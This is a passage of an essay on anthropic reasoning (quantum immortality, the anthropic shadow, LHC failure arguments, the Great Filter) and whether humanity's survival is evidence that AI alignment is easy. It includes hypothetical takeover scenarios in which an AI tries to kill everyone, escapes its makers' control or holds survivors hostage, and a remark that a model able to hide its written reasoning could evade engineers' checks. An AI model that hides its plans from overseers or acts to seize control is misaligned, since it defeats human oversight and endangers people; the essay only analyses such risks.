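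The other way is to follow your own path. You have a 90% chance of guessing wrong, and if you do, quantum immortality guarantees that you will find yourself in the branch with seven heads. You were certain to wake up whether you guessed right or wrong, so waking up leaves the probability that you guessed right at 10%.

| | Guess right | Guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before going to sleep | 10% | 90% |
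| Share still alive in the morning | 10% | 0.7% |
| Rescaled once, over all survivors | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Rescaled separately for right and wrong guesses | 10% | 90% |

The last row treats the 0.7% as if it were still the whole 90%. Turchin connects this to a view that personal identity depends on the path that led to you. Suppose a machine copies you and then copies the copy. Following the path gives you a 1/2 chance of being the original and a 1/4 chance of being each copy, whereas counting the people at the end gives you a 1/3 chance of being each of them.

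But following a path isn't enough to keep the guess at 10%, because all but one part in 128 of the 90% that leads to a wrong guess also leads to death. To keep it at 10%, you also have to assume that your path cannot end, which is the claim in dispute.

In Miller and Turchin's comparison with AI, the digit stands for how hard alignment is and the coins for luck. Their pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is much smaller than feared, and that if it isn't, humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving by luck. If humanity does survive, counting survivors gives a 93.4% probability that alignment was easy, while following one's own path leaves the probability at 10%.

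The comparison with guessing a digit is imperfect. About one in ten people who guess a digit will be right, but we can't find ten civilisations of which one has easy alignment, so the 10% chance that alignment is easy can only be a degree of belief. Some of what people call luck may also be a fixed fact. If a company happens to choose a training method that works, the choice might vary between branches, but whether the method works might not.

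### Being sure of tomorrow's evidence

If you are certain that you will wake up tomorrow with good reason to be 93.4% confident in your guess, you should be that confident today. So you can't consistently believe that your guess has a 10% chance of being right when you go to bed, that it will have a 93.4% chance when you wake up, and that you are certain to wake up.

Carlsmith explains how your present belief limits how far you can expect to change your mind. If you think AI doom is 1% likely, you should think it less than 10% likely that you will ever put it at 10%. For the same reason, if you are 10% confident in your guess, you should put the chance of ever becoming 93.4% confident at no more than 10 ÷ 93.4, or 10.7%. Without quantum immortality, this is exactly your chance of waking up, so the figures are consistent. A contradiction appears only if you also assume that you are certain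 to survive.

In the journal version of their article, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that an AI pessimist who believes in quantum immortality must either reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it. The LessWrong version offers three responses.

One option is to give up on estimating these probabilities, or to ignore quantum immortality. Ignoring quantum immortality removes the contradiction, but without the estimates people couldn't make some practical decisions. Miller and Turchin give the example of a long-term investor, whose shares are worth having only if humanity survives. They think shares in AI companies would do best if the pessimists are right about AI's power and humanity gets lucky. The investor needs to know how likely that is compared with humanity surviving because AI was weaker than feared. Counting survivors gives an answer, which the investor can use without expecting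 to survive.

Another response is to "bite the Bayesian bullet" and become 93.4% confident in the guess before going to sleep. But suppose ten people each guess a different value for the same digit. Each would have the same reason to be 93.4% confident, but only one would be right. A LessWrong commenter suggested testing this directly by having people guess many digits and check them immediately. They would be right about 10% of the time. A pessimist about AI who reasoned this way would become an optimist without learning anything about AI.

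Miller and Turchin call the third response a future anthropic shadow. On this view, your future survival can affect the random events you see now, so you might have a premonition of seven heads, or see wars or chip shortages that slow AI. Suppose the machine tosses the coins at bedtime, while you watch, and doesn't act on the result until you are asleep. You will be alive to see the coins however they land, so the Born rule gives seven heads a probability of 1 in 128. A future shadow would have to raise that probability before the machine had harmed anyone. Turchin suggests this could happen if selection applies to our whole lives rather than to single moments, but he admits it is unclear how the weight of future branches could affect the past.

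A commenter offered a simpler interpretation, comparing belief in quantum immortality to hearing from a genie that you will live forever. If the genie said this only to players who would wake up, hearing it would justify 93.4% confidence at bedtime. But under quantum immortality, every player has a surviving branch, including those who guessed wrong, so the genie would say it to everyone and players would learn nothing about the digit.

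For the same reason, we can't yet use humanity's future survival as evidence that alignment is easy. In the first example about this century, learning that humanity would survive lowered the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 9.5%. But there was also a 47.5% chance of extinction, after which the Martian would raise that probability to 94.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two probabilities still average 50%. If we ignored extinction because nobody on Earth would be there to see it, our probability today would be wrong.

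Forecasts that assume survival can hide this mistake. *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* criticises the question "When will human-level AI arrive, given that civilisation doesn't collapse first?" It suggests that most people probably answer for a world where collapse is impossible instead. In our example, alignment is easy in 90.5% of the futures in which humanity survives. Someone who imagined that extinction was impossible would have no reason to change their initial 50% estimate that alignment is easy.

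### Whether survival can teach us about fixed facts

Quila, who looked for a consistent reason for our survival, thought that continued survival should not change our beliefs about fixed facts, because we could not observe anything else.

Quila's example was a device that uses quantum randomness to kill its user with probability (n − 1)/n, where n is very large. Quila argued that a user who built it correctly and survives learns nothing about any fixed fact, because they always expected to find themselves in a branch where they survive.

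But the example assumes that the user built the device correctly, so there is no doubt about how dangerous it is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user made a mistake and the device is harmless. If n is a million and the user survives, counting by weight raises the probability that the device is harmless from 1% to 99.99%. Under quila's rule, the probability would stay at 1%, even if the user survived ten more times.

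Quila also said that learning that we will survive would not change the relative probabilities of the different ways of surviving. That is correct, but it implies that we should update. In the pi experiment, you are about 14 times as likely to be right and alive as to be wrong and alive. If we keep that ratio and exclude the outcomes in which you die, the probability that you guessed correctly is 93.4%.

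With low confidence, quila extended the claim to a universe with only one world. The hospital patient is a counterexample, because waking up was evidence of having had the safer surgeon. In many-worlds the claim is harder to refute, because some branch contains a survivor whether the guess was right or wrong. The odds that it was right are then

1/9 × (weight of surviving branches if right ÷ weight of surviving branches if wrong)

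This is 1/9 × 128, or about 14 to 1. If we count only whether a surviving branch exists, the fraction in brackets becomes 1 ÷ 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The table compares the two ways of counting and adds the results for AI under our earlier assumptions.

| What counts | Guess was right | Alignment is hard, e = 0.02 | Alignment is hard, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of branches with survivors | 93.4% | 49.6% | 36.1% |
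| Whether any branch has survivors | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Ignoring the weights has the same effect as using the narrow reference class, and it has a similar problem. Suppose one theory gives two results weights of 0.36 and 0.64, and another theory reverses the weights. Both theories imply that each result occurs in some branch, so an experimenter who ignored the weights could never find evidence for one theory over the other. Believers in quantum immortality use the weights for ordinary experiments, so they need a reason to ignore them when the experiment can kill the observer.

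O'Brien tells a story that shows how much harm this exception could do. In it, people have depended on a new type of fusion reactor for more than twenty years when physicists find that, according to their best theory, the reactors should set off vacuum decay and destroy everyone within five minutes. Scientists eventually conclude that the theory is right and that quantum immortality explains why they are still alive. O'Brien uses the story to argue that people in this position would stop being afraid.

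Suppose the theory implies an even chance of destruction every five minutes. Twenty years contain about 2.1 million such periods, so the weight of the surviving branches is 1 in 2 to the power of 2.1 million. If the scientists count by weight and think there is even a one in a trillion chance that the theory is wrong and the reactors are safe, they should conclude that the theory is almost certainly wrong. If they ignore the weights, they have no reason to doubt it. They might then cause famine and war by shutting down harmless reactors, or keep running the next dangerous machine because they think they can't die. These consequences seem worse than the ones O'Brien identifies for rejecting quantum immortality.

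Someone who is unsure about many-worlds will get a result between the two. Suppose you give many-worlds a 50% chance and think that, if it is true, only the existence of a survivor counts. After you wake up from the pi experiment, the probability that you guessed correctly is 18%, and the probability of many-worlds is 90%. With e = 0.5, the probability that alignment is hard would fall to 44% given our survival so far.

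### One survivor is not humanity

Even if quantum immortality were true, it would guarantee only your own survival. In October 2025 Turchin listed ways a person might outlive everyone else after an AI catastrophe. The AI might break down before killing them, leaving them in the ruins, perhaps with a few others. It might keep them as a hostage for experiments or for bargaining with aliens. It might preserve many people in order to torture them. Aliens or a friendly AI elsewhere might rescue the survivor, or the survivor might merge with the AI that killed everyone else. The survivor might also already be in a simulation that an unfriendly AI has failed to turn off completely.

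Turchin says these scenarios depend on following your own path. If you instead count all the minds that think they are you, most of them are in worlds where AI is aligned or nobody has built it.

Suppose the earlier figures for this century are right, and that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving if AI kills almost everyone. Counting by weight, someone alive at the end of the century has a 99.9% chance of living in a world where humanity survived. But someone who follows their own path and believes it cannot end would expect a 47.5% chance of outliving nearly everyone else. Quantum immortality would then be a reason to fear an AI catastrophe even more.

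This also affects what a believer can learn from the present. If an AI had already tried to kill everyone, a believer would expect to be alive, but would usually expect to find other people dead. So although a believer learns nothing from their own survival, seeing billions of other people alive should lower their probability that alignment is hard to 36.1% if e = 0.5, the same figure the Martian reached.

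The exception is a catastrophe that must kill everyone or nobody. Vacuum decay is like this, because any accident that prevented it would save the whole planet. An AI catastrophe might be partly like this, since a fault that stopped the AI could save many people at once, and the evidence would then be weaker. But if an AI killed people by disease, weapons or starvation, some of them would have time to see what was happening, so people could have observed something other than continued safety.

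### Planning for success without expecting it

It can be sensible to prepare for an outcome you think is unlikely. In April 2022 Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was almost certain to die, published an essay urging people to help it "die with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the odds counts as the same progress whether they go from 1:1,000 to 1:500 or from 1:2 to 1:1. The probability of survival rises by only 0.1 percentage points in the first case but by almost 17 in the second, so someone choosing between projects still needs to know the probabilities.

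Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the phrase discouraging. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player thinks about which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and plays to be ready if one turns up, knowing that it probably won't.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case humanity has a 95% chance of surviving; a 20% chance that it is hard but solvable, in which case the chance of surviving is 20%; and a 30% chance that nobody can solve it in time, in which case humanity has no chance. Humanity's overall chance of surviving is then 51.5%.

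Suppose a research project helps only in the solvable case, where it raises the chance of survival from 20% to 30%. The overall chance of survival then rises to 53.5%. The project may well be worth doing, even though there is an 80% chance it will make no difference. The researchers can plan as if alignment were hard but solvable without believing that it probably is.

Suppose a rushed plan would raise the chance of survival in the solvable case to 40% but lower it in the easy case from 95% to 85%. The gain would add four percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the loss would subtract five, so the plan would make extinction more likely. People who had told themselves that only the solvable case mattered would go ahead with it.

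Yudkowsky's essay warned against this way of thinking. When people meet an unpleasant fact, they may say that they are doomed if it is true, so they might as well assume it isn't. Then they do the same with the next unpleasant fact. If five independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 3,125. Yudkowsky thought people could stake everything on an improbable assumption at most once, if ever. He expected most surviving worlds to contain people who had faced the bad news and were ready to take advantage when something unexpectedly went well.

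Some of Ladish's readers thought that talk of outs could encourage the same mistake. A Magic player can often work out which cards would win, but nobody knows every way humanity could survive AI. Someone who thinks they have found the only way might take drastic action and ruin others they hadn't noticed. Ladish replied that playing to your outs often means looking for them first, and that it doesn't justify bad plans.

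Belief in quantum immortality makes it especially easy to assume success, because there is always some branch where humanity is lucky enough to survive. If survival in some branch were all that mattered, nobody would have any reason to work on AI safety. But people can change the total weight of the branches where humanity survives, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer in many-worlds should care about future worlds in proportion to their weight. Such a person has the same reason as anyone else to want a research project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 51.5% to 53.5%.

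## Are lucky accidents evidence that AI would have killed us?

In September 2008 a mechanical failure shut down the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, shortly after its launch. Some people suggested that a working collider would have destroyed the world, so survivors could only have seen a broken one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked whether it would take 10, 20 or 50 failures for us to take this explanation seriously.

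Similarly, if wars, chip shortages and cancelled projects kept delaying powerful AI systems, would that be evidence that those systems would have killed us?

### Thirteen failures

Yudkowsky adapted his question from an exercise by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which you ask yourself how many heads in a row would convince you that a coin is fixed. Your answer shows how unlikely you thought a fixed coin was to begin with.

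In the comments, Z. M. Davis worked out an answer for the collider. He supposed that the odds against a deadly collider were a billion to one, and that a safe collider had a 1 in 5 chance of failing at each attempt. If the collider was deadly, he reasoned, survivors were practically certain to see a failure, because a success would leave no survivors. Each failure would therefore multiply the odds of a deadly collider by 5, and thirteen failures would multiply them by 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, making a deadly collider slightly more likely than not.

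A commenter called simon found the mistake. The chance that a magnet breaks doesn't depend on what the collider would do if the magnet worked. If a deadly collider also has a 1 in 5 chance of failing, the full calculation for 13 attempts looks like this.

| Evidence | Probability if the collider is deadly | Probability if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alive after 13 attempts | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |
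| All 13 attempts failed, given that everyone is alive | 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Both together | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion |

Davis used only the second row. The first row cancels it exactly, as in Thomas's example of the eruptions, so the odds are still a billion to one against a deadly collider after 13 failures or after 100. A successful run would be informative, because people could survive it only if the collider was safe. The LHC began colliding particles in late 2009, and everyone survived.

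For AI, this means that learning of a lucky accident can cancel the reassurance we get from survival, but it can't make alignment look harder than it did before we took survival into account. With e at 0.5, survival lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 36.1%. If we then learn that no system able to kill everyone ever ran, because a fire destroyed the only factory that could make the chips, the probability goes back up to 50%. It goes no higher because the fire was equally likely whether alignment was easy or hard.

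But when an accident interrupts an attack, the attack itself is evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose an AI system tries to kill everyone and would have succeeded if a power cut hadn't stopped it partway through. On the earlier figures, such an attempt is 18 times as likely if alignment is hard, which raises the probability of hard alignment from 50% to 94.7%. The attempt would be equally strong evidence if a skilled engineer had stopped the system instead.

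Accidents could also be evidence if they had a common cause with the danger. Simon mentioned an unknown law of physics that both broke colliders and made them deadly. More mundane causes usually deserve attention first. One commenter thought a secret group of saboteurs was more likely than a deadly collider. If the chance of such a group was one in a million, and it would have stopped every attempt, sabotage would still be about 1,000 times as probable as a deadly collider after Davis's 13 failures. Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers who named the anthropic shadow, made some allowance for foul play and decided he would start to take the deadly collider seriously after about 30 unrelated mishaps.

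### The survivors Davis needed

Davis's answer would be right if our survival were no evidence about whether the collider was deadly. He needs P(W | S) = P(W), where W means the collider would destroy the world and S means we survive. Yudkowsky defended this assumption in the thread. He said he was using self-sampling without self-indication, which he knew was wrong, but he had nothing better.

As with the Cold War, SSA supports Davis's argument only if the universe is very large and the reference class is limited to survivors. Simon later pointed out a strange consequence of the argument. By Bayes' rule, P(W | S) = P(W) implies P(S | W) = P(S), so a machine's ability to destroy the world has no effect on our chance of survival.

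Allan Crossman offered an example in Davis's favour. God creates ten people in red rooms, then tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten million more in blue rooms. If you wake in a red room, it seems you should conclude that the blue rooms are almost certainly empty. Under SSA, the odds are about a million to one that they are empty, while under SIA the odds are even. But the coin decides whether the people in blue rooms ever exist, whereas a deadly collider would kill people who were already alive when it was switched on.

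Benya Fallenstein's example fits the collider better. Guards hold 10,000 prisoners and each morning take away nine tenths of those left, chosen at random. Some prisoners think the guards free those they take, and others think the guards shoot them. On the fourth morning you are the only one left. If the guards shot the others, every living member of the group is still in prison, compared with only one in 10,000 if they freed them, so Davis's method would favour shooting by 10,000 to 1. But your chance of being the last one left was one in 10,000 either way, so you have learned nothing about what happened to the others. The economist Robin Hanson eventually sided with simon and Fallenstein, and said the case strengthened his decision to accept SIA.

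### A world that never built the machine

Another commenter, steven, criticised the accident theory on its own terms. If observer selection worked as Davis assumed, he wrote, survivors of a deadly collider should expect to find themselves in a world with "the propensity not to build the LHC", rather than one that built it and was saved by a string of coincidences.

The numbers support him. Suppose one world in ten never builds a collider, and the other nine make 13 attempts each. If colliders are deadly, survivors in worlds that never built one outnumber survivors who have seen 13 failures by about 136 million to 1. Even someone who ignores the first row of the table should then be surprised to see 13 failures. If their reference class includes all the survivors, the failures favour a deadly collider by only 10 to 1, instead of 1.2 billion to 1, and further failures can't raise the ratio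 above 10 to 1.

That limit depends on what fraction of worlds would never build the collider. One reader thought nearly every human civilisation would build one eventually. Another replied that modern science might easily never have started. If only one world in a million never built a collider, the limit would be a million to 1, still far below Davis's billion.

In the same thread, a user called komponisto asked whether the fact that nobody had yet built "transhuman AI" implied that building it would necessarily wipe out humanity. About five years later the researcher Carl Shulman replied, "No." Another reader then asked whether the absence of such AI at least made that outcome more probable, and by how much. By simon's reasoning it doesn't, unless deadly AI is also harder to build. In 2008 nobody knew how to build transhuman AI, and nobody would have known how even if it was going to be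 harmless.

### Karlin's future shadow

The accidents discussed so far protect people from something that would otherwise already have killed them. Miller and Turchin's future anthropic shadow is a bolder idea, because it would make wars and chip shortages more common before the danger arrived.

Anatoly Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) argues that if the future shadow is real, people who believe that artificial general intelligence is close, dangerous and hard to align should take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe by the early 2030s that sets AI back by years or decades without killing everyone. Karlin thought the most likely catastrophe was a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips. The alternative was a bioterrorist attack linked to AI, after which people everywhere might refuse to tolerate the technology.

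Karlin's forecast rests on the strong self-sampling assumption, a version of SSA in which you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, past, present and future. He adds that futures with many observers outweigh those that end early, so the pasts that lead to populous futures are more probable.

The last step does not follow from the sampling assumption alone. Suppose there are ten real histories that are identical through December 2026. In nine of them AI kills everyone in 2030, and in the tenth humanity goes on to have a million times as many moments of experience as the other nine together. A moment drawn at random from all ten histories almost certainly comes from the tenth. But we know our moment is in December 2026, and every history contains the same number of moments from that month, so the chance that we are in the tenth is only 1 in 10.

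The long future can raise it only if it contains extra moments that feel like 2026. Karlin suggests that it could, because future beings might remember their ancestors or simulate them. If people in the tenth history ran 90 simulations of our present, 91 of the 100 versions of this moment would belong to that history. But Karlin also expects these beings to simulate people who were doomed, so living in a simulation of 2026 would not mean that the events around us lead to survival. He concedes that the theory could be false, and that nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences.

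Even if we accept the premise and treat survival as guaranteed, only someone who began almost certain that alignment is hard would reach Karlin's conclusion. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to easy alignment, a 1% chance to a war that delays AI long enough for people to solve a hard problem, and an 89% chance to extinction. If survival were guaranteed, the probability of easy alignment would rise to 91% and that of the war to 9%, so they should conclude that alignment is probably easy. If they had started with a 0.1% chance of easy alignment and the same 1% chance of war, the probability of the war would rise to 91%.

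The war would also have to change the eventual outcome. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years and a nuclear one by several decades, and he doubts that the survivors would use the time to solve alignment. In a comment on Karlin's essay, Turchin objected that five years would not be enough, because the period after the war would need to contain far more observers than lived before it. He thought this would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilisation. At around 130 million births a year, 1,000 years would add 130 billion people, slightly more than have been born so far, while five years would add fewer than one billion. As an example of such a period, Turchin imagined a world where constant drone attacks destroy every large computing centre and chip factory, but small workshops can still make the drones.

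Another commenter compared the theory to a belief that God has given the human soul a power to protect civilisation. The commenter wrote that few people on the forum would take that belief seriously, but that many accept the same claim when it is put in the language of anthropics.

### What happened after the forecast

By early December 2026, no war over Taiwan had begun, and no AI-linked plague had turned the world against AI. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* explains that the most advanced chips still come from the company TSMC in Taiwan, and that China has not ruled out taking the island by force. So the vulnerability Karlin described remains.

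His deadline has not passed either. Suppose the future shadow made a setback certain by the end of 2032, and equally likely in each month from May 2025. The setback would have had about a 21% chance of happening by now. If we ignore the small chance of a setback without the shadow, the fact that none has happened lowers the theory's probability from, say, 10% to 8%.

A different war did test how easily a conflict could slow AI. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), this cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories need. Iran also struck Amazon and Oracle data centres, though these were not AI facilities. This disruption looks like the kind of accident that a future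 shadow might make more likely.

In April, Epoch AI expected the war to have little effect on AI unless it escalated dramatically. Chips are so profitable that their makers can outbid almost everyone else for scarce supplies. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories. The greater risk was that Gulf states would have less money to invest in AI, but most AI investment comes from elsewhere.

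Investment has kept growing. According to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, but the four companies' combined plans were still at least $80 billion higher than Fitzgerald's January estimate. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found that demand for AI remained strong.

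The world is investing heavily in AI, so it is hardly inclined to avoid building it. People who believe only in the ordinary shadow can answer that deadly systems don't exist yet, so nothing has filtered out the worlds that invest heavily. People who believe in a future shadow think the filter is already operating, so the boom should surprise them and give them a mild reason to doubt their theory.

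Much of Karlin's forecast is too loose to test in this way. He expected "increasingly weird and unlikely events", and a believer could count almost any war as one. He also allowed that delay might be more dangerous than speed, in which case the surviving worlds would be the ones that hurried, and survival would not require a war. He even suggests that the shadow may explain why Taiwan dominates chip-making, but the history of any industry looks improbable if we examine it closely enough. In Taiwan's case, executives from Texas Instruments first visited in 1968, when one of them was furious to find soy sauce on his steak and a meeting with the economy minister ended badly, yet the company opened a plant there the next year.

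The physicists Holger Nielsen and Ninomiya proposed a better test for the collider. They had a theory in which the future could bring bad luck to machines like the LHC, and had treated the cancellation of an American collider as weak evidence for the theory. They suggested that CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, draw a card at random from a deck of one spade and 100 million hearts, and agree to restrict or abandon the machine if the spade came up. Drawing the spade would have been impressive because they had named the accident in advance and knew its ordinary probability. But nobody named the chip shortages or the war in Iran in advance as the event that would save us from AI.

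### Choosing a policy in advance

Yudkowsky ended his post by asking whether, after 100 failures, it would make sense to keep the collider ready and switch it on only after an act of nuclear terrorism or an economic crash. If switching it on would destroy the world, any survivors would be in worlds where these disasters had not happened.

A commenter called Yvain explained why this helps nobody, using an example with ten quantum branches and a terrorist attack due in only one of them. A week after the attack, the collider kills everyone in that branch. People in the other nine are no safer, because terrorists were never going to attack them, so the policy only adds more deaths. Another commenter compared it to shooting yourself in the head whenever someone steps on your foot, so that you are less likely to experience being stepped on.

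Christopher King, who made the point about the diamond in the earlier coin example, has a more general argument about choosing policies in advance. In it, you write instructions for your future self before a danger arrives. He then replaces your possible death with an afterlife in which you still exist but can't do anything. Everything else happens just as it would if you were dead, and you value each outcome the same as before, so the best instructions must be the same in both cases. But in the afterlife version you never stop existing, so there is no selection effect to correct for. If the best instructions there don't use the anthropic shadow, then neither do the best instructions for someone who can really die.

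King illustrates this with a game. A coin is equally likely to be harmless (it always lands on 0) or fair (it lands on 0 or 1 with equal probability). Before each toss, you state the probability p that it will land on 1. If x is the result, your friend Timmy gets 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) cookies, a formula that rewards honest and accurate forecasts. If the coin lands on 1, you die, but Timmy still gets his cookies.

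What should you say after seven 0s? If surviving had taught you nothing, the coin would still be equally likely to be harmless or fair, and p would be 25%. The ordinary calculation gives

p = (1/2)⁹ ÷ (1/2 + (1/2)⁸) = 1/258

or about 0.4%. Anyone choosing a policy before the game should pick 1/258, because a policy of saying 25% would cost Timmy about 30 cookies on average at that toss alone.

This assumes that you care what happens after your death. But someone who ignored every outcome in which they died wouldn't choose 25% either. They would count only the cookies Timmy gets when the coin lands on 0, and he gets the most of those if p is zero. So in this game you would be too cautious if you accepted the shadow, and not cautious enough if you ignored your own death. King's argument is less secure for people who did not exist before the danger began, since they could not have chosen a policy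 beforehand, and he says such cases still puzzle him.

### Anthropic angels

If the LHC had failed a thousand times for a thousand different reasons, the failures would surely be evidence of something. King agrees, but thinks they would be evidence of a protective mechanism, which he calls an anthropic angel. It could be Superman secretly sabotaging the collider, or something outside the universe that rewinds it after every disaster. He compares this to a forgetful person who somehow never loses a favourite fedora. After enough strange coincidences, the person should suspect that something is protecting the hat, and nobody would explain the coincidences by saying that the person could only observe worlds in which they still had the hat.

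If an angel stopped only deadly machines, simon's assumption that failures are equally likely whether or not the machine is deadly would be false. Suppose the chance of a deadly collider is one in a billion and the chance of such an angel is one in a million, so the chance of both is one in a million billion. Each failure would multiply the odds of this pair, relative to a safe collider with ordinary faults, by 5, so the pair would become the more likely explanation after 22 failures. By then, sabotage or a design fault would probably be a far better explanation than either.

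Under the shadow, each escape is a sign that the danger is great and that our luck could end at the next attempt, whereas under the angel it is a reason to expect another escape. King wouldn't protest against switching on a deadly collider that had failed a thousand times, because he would expect it to fail again.

Turchin replied that King's angels and quantum immortality eventually merge. He argued that if people had survived ten failures of a deadly collider through quantum immortality, they would most likely be in a branch where something such as an alien had stopped it, because that is more probable than ten separate accidents. Whether it is more probable depends on the numbers, and the calculation is the same without quantum immortality. If each accident had a 1 in 5 chance and the alien had a one in a billion chance, luck would still be about 100 times as probable as the alien after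 ten failures, and the alien would become more probable only at the thirteenth.

He also drew a more cautious lesson than King. Someone who has survived several rounds of Russian roulette should still stop playing, and anyone who has survived a long time is probably underestimating the risks around them. The advice about roulette is sound because we already know the gun is loaded. But when we don't know how great the danger was, Thomas's reply about the eruptions applies.

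If something has been protecting us from AI, it is probably ordinary, such as engineers who catch bad models before release, and it might not protect us from the next system. Its past success is a good reason to expect more protection, but only from similar systems. For example, if engineers have kept us safe by reading the reasoning that models write out, their success so far gives us little reason to expect that they will catch a model that can hide its plans.

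## What the absence of alien AI adds

No AI from another planet has killed us either, and astronomers see no sign of one. This looks like another clean record, covering billions of planets instead of 40 AI systems. If other civilisations have built AI, and AI tends to escape its makers' control, some of it should have had time to spread across the galaxy.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson (1998) argued that our descendants have a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to spread through the universe at close to the speed of light within a million years. Only a few of them would need to want to go. They would change the places they reached, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and astronomers could see these changes from far away. Yet nothing seems to have spread this way among roughly a billion trillion stars.

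Something must therefore stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation. Hanson called this the Great Filter. His steps from dead matter to expansion include a suitable star system, the first molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life and animals that use tools. At least one step must be much harder than it looks, or several must be fairly hard. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) gives an example with eleven steps that each have a 1% chance. The chance of completing them all is 1 in 10²², and the observable universe has about 10²² stars.

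If the hard steps towards a civilisation that spreads through space are ahead of us rather than behind us, civilisations like ours nearly always fail. The absence of visible aliens is a bad sign for our future only in that case. Finding alien life would suggest that the early steps are easy, which would make it more likely that the hard ones are still ahead. Hanson therefore thought that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news, and Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless.

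Wilman and colleagues include misaligned AI among the possible filters ahead of us. But an AI that destroys its makers may keep running and spread through space, in which case space won't be empty. AI can explain the absence of aliens only if it stops civilisations from expanding and doesn't expand itself.

### Why SIA makes an expanding AI less likely

In 2010 Katja Grace used this point to argue that AI is less of a threat than it seems. If we were about to build an AI that would remake all the space it could reach, we would have to be the first to do so in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Otherwise we would see what an earlier AI had done. So the whole filter would have to be behind us. SIA counts against that, because a filter behind us leaves few civilisations at our stage.

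This example compares two worlds that start out equally likely. In the early-filter world, only one civilisation ever reaches our stage, and it builds an AI that expands. In the late-filter world, 1,000 civilisations reach our stage, and only one of them builds such an AI. In both worlds, everyone at our stage sees an empty sky, because the expansion hasn't started yet.

Without SIA, the chance that our civilisation will build the expanding AI is about 50%. SIA gives the late-filter world 1,000 times the weight, so the chance that we are in the early-filter world is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. We could also be the one civilisation in the late-filter world that builds an expanding AI, which adds about another 0.1% and brings the total to about 0.2%.

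Grace applied this to friendly and hostile AI alike. It is not a reason to feel safe, because the other 999 civilisations in the late-filter world all fail to expand, possibly because they go extinct. Her more general argument, *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead*, concludes that most of the filter is probably still to come. So although SIA blocks the ordinary doomsday argument, it produces another when combined with the absence of visible aliens. Hanson accepted Grace's argument and wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

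*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's model leaves out something we know, which is how old the universe is. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, include the date and get a similar result. They write q for the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand, and γ for how often such civilisations appear. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of γ, so they give it a starting probability proportional to 1/γ. SIA multiplies this by γ, because that is how many civilisations are in our position. The chance that our region is still empty is e^(−γqK), where K depends on the age of the universe and the speed of travel. Adding up over all values of γ gives

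∫ (1/γ) × γ × e^(−γqK) dγ = 1 ÷ (qK)

The weight of each value of q is therefore its starting probability divided by q. If q starts out equally likely to be 50% or 5%, SIA raises the probability that it is 5% to 91%. The date affects only K, which is the same for every q and cancels. A more thorough search of the sky that found nothing would also change only K, so we would learn nothing more about q.

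The probability under SSA depends on the reference class. Suppose an expanding AI creates a million conscious minds for every person in a civilisation like ours. If the class includes those minds, people at our stage are one in a million of its members in the early-filter world and about one in 1,000 in the late-filter world. The early-filter world then has a probability of about 0.1%, the same as under SIA. If the class includes only people at our stage, they are all of its members in both worlds, and the probability stays at 50%.

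Grace thought that if AIs are left out of the reference class, the ordinary doomsday argument should make us strongly expect an AI explosion, assuming the alternative is a long human future. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace found that SSA's results vary with the choice of reference class, while SIA reliably implies that people have underestimated the risk of extinction.

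### Simulated civilisations

Carl Shulman and Mark Xu argued that anyone who follows SIA this far must also count simulated people, if simulated people can be conscious. A civilisation that had spread between galaxies could run an enormous number of simulations of people at our stage.

Suppose the one expansion in each of the two worlds leads to a million simulated civilisations like ours. The early-filter world now has 1,000,001 civilisations in our apparent position, and the late-filter world has 1,001,000. The probability of the early-filter world goes back up to about 50%, and more than 99.9% of the civilisations that seem to be at our stage are simulated. Shulman and Xu concluded that SIA favours our being in a simulation and has no strong implications for where the filter lies in the world outside the simulation. They did not endorse SIA.

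In the comments, one reader pointed out that Grace's argument still works for people who assume they are not simulated, since they exclude the simulated copies from the count. The reader also thought simulated people had little reason for optimism, because simulating an early civilisation takes far fewer resources than simulating one that fills a galaxy, so most simulations would probably end before anyone in them reached other stars.

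I would not put much weight on either conclusion, and neither depends on how hard alignment is.

### If life is rare

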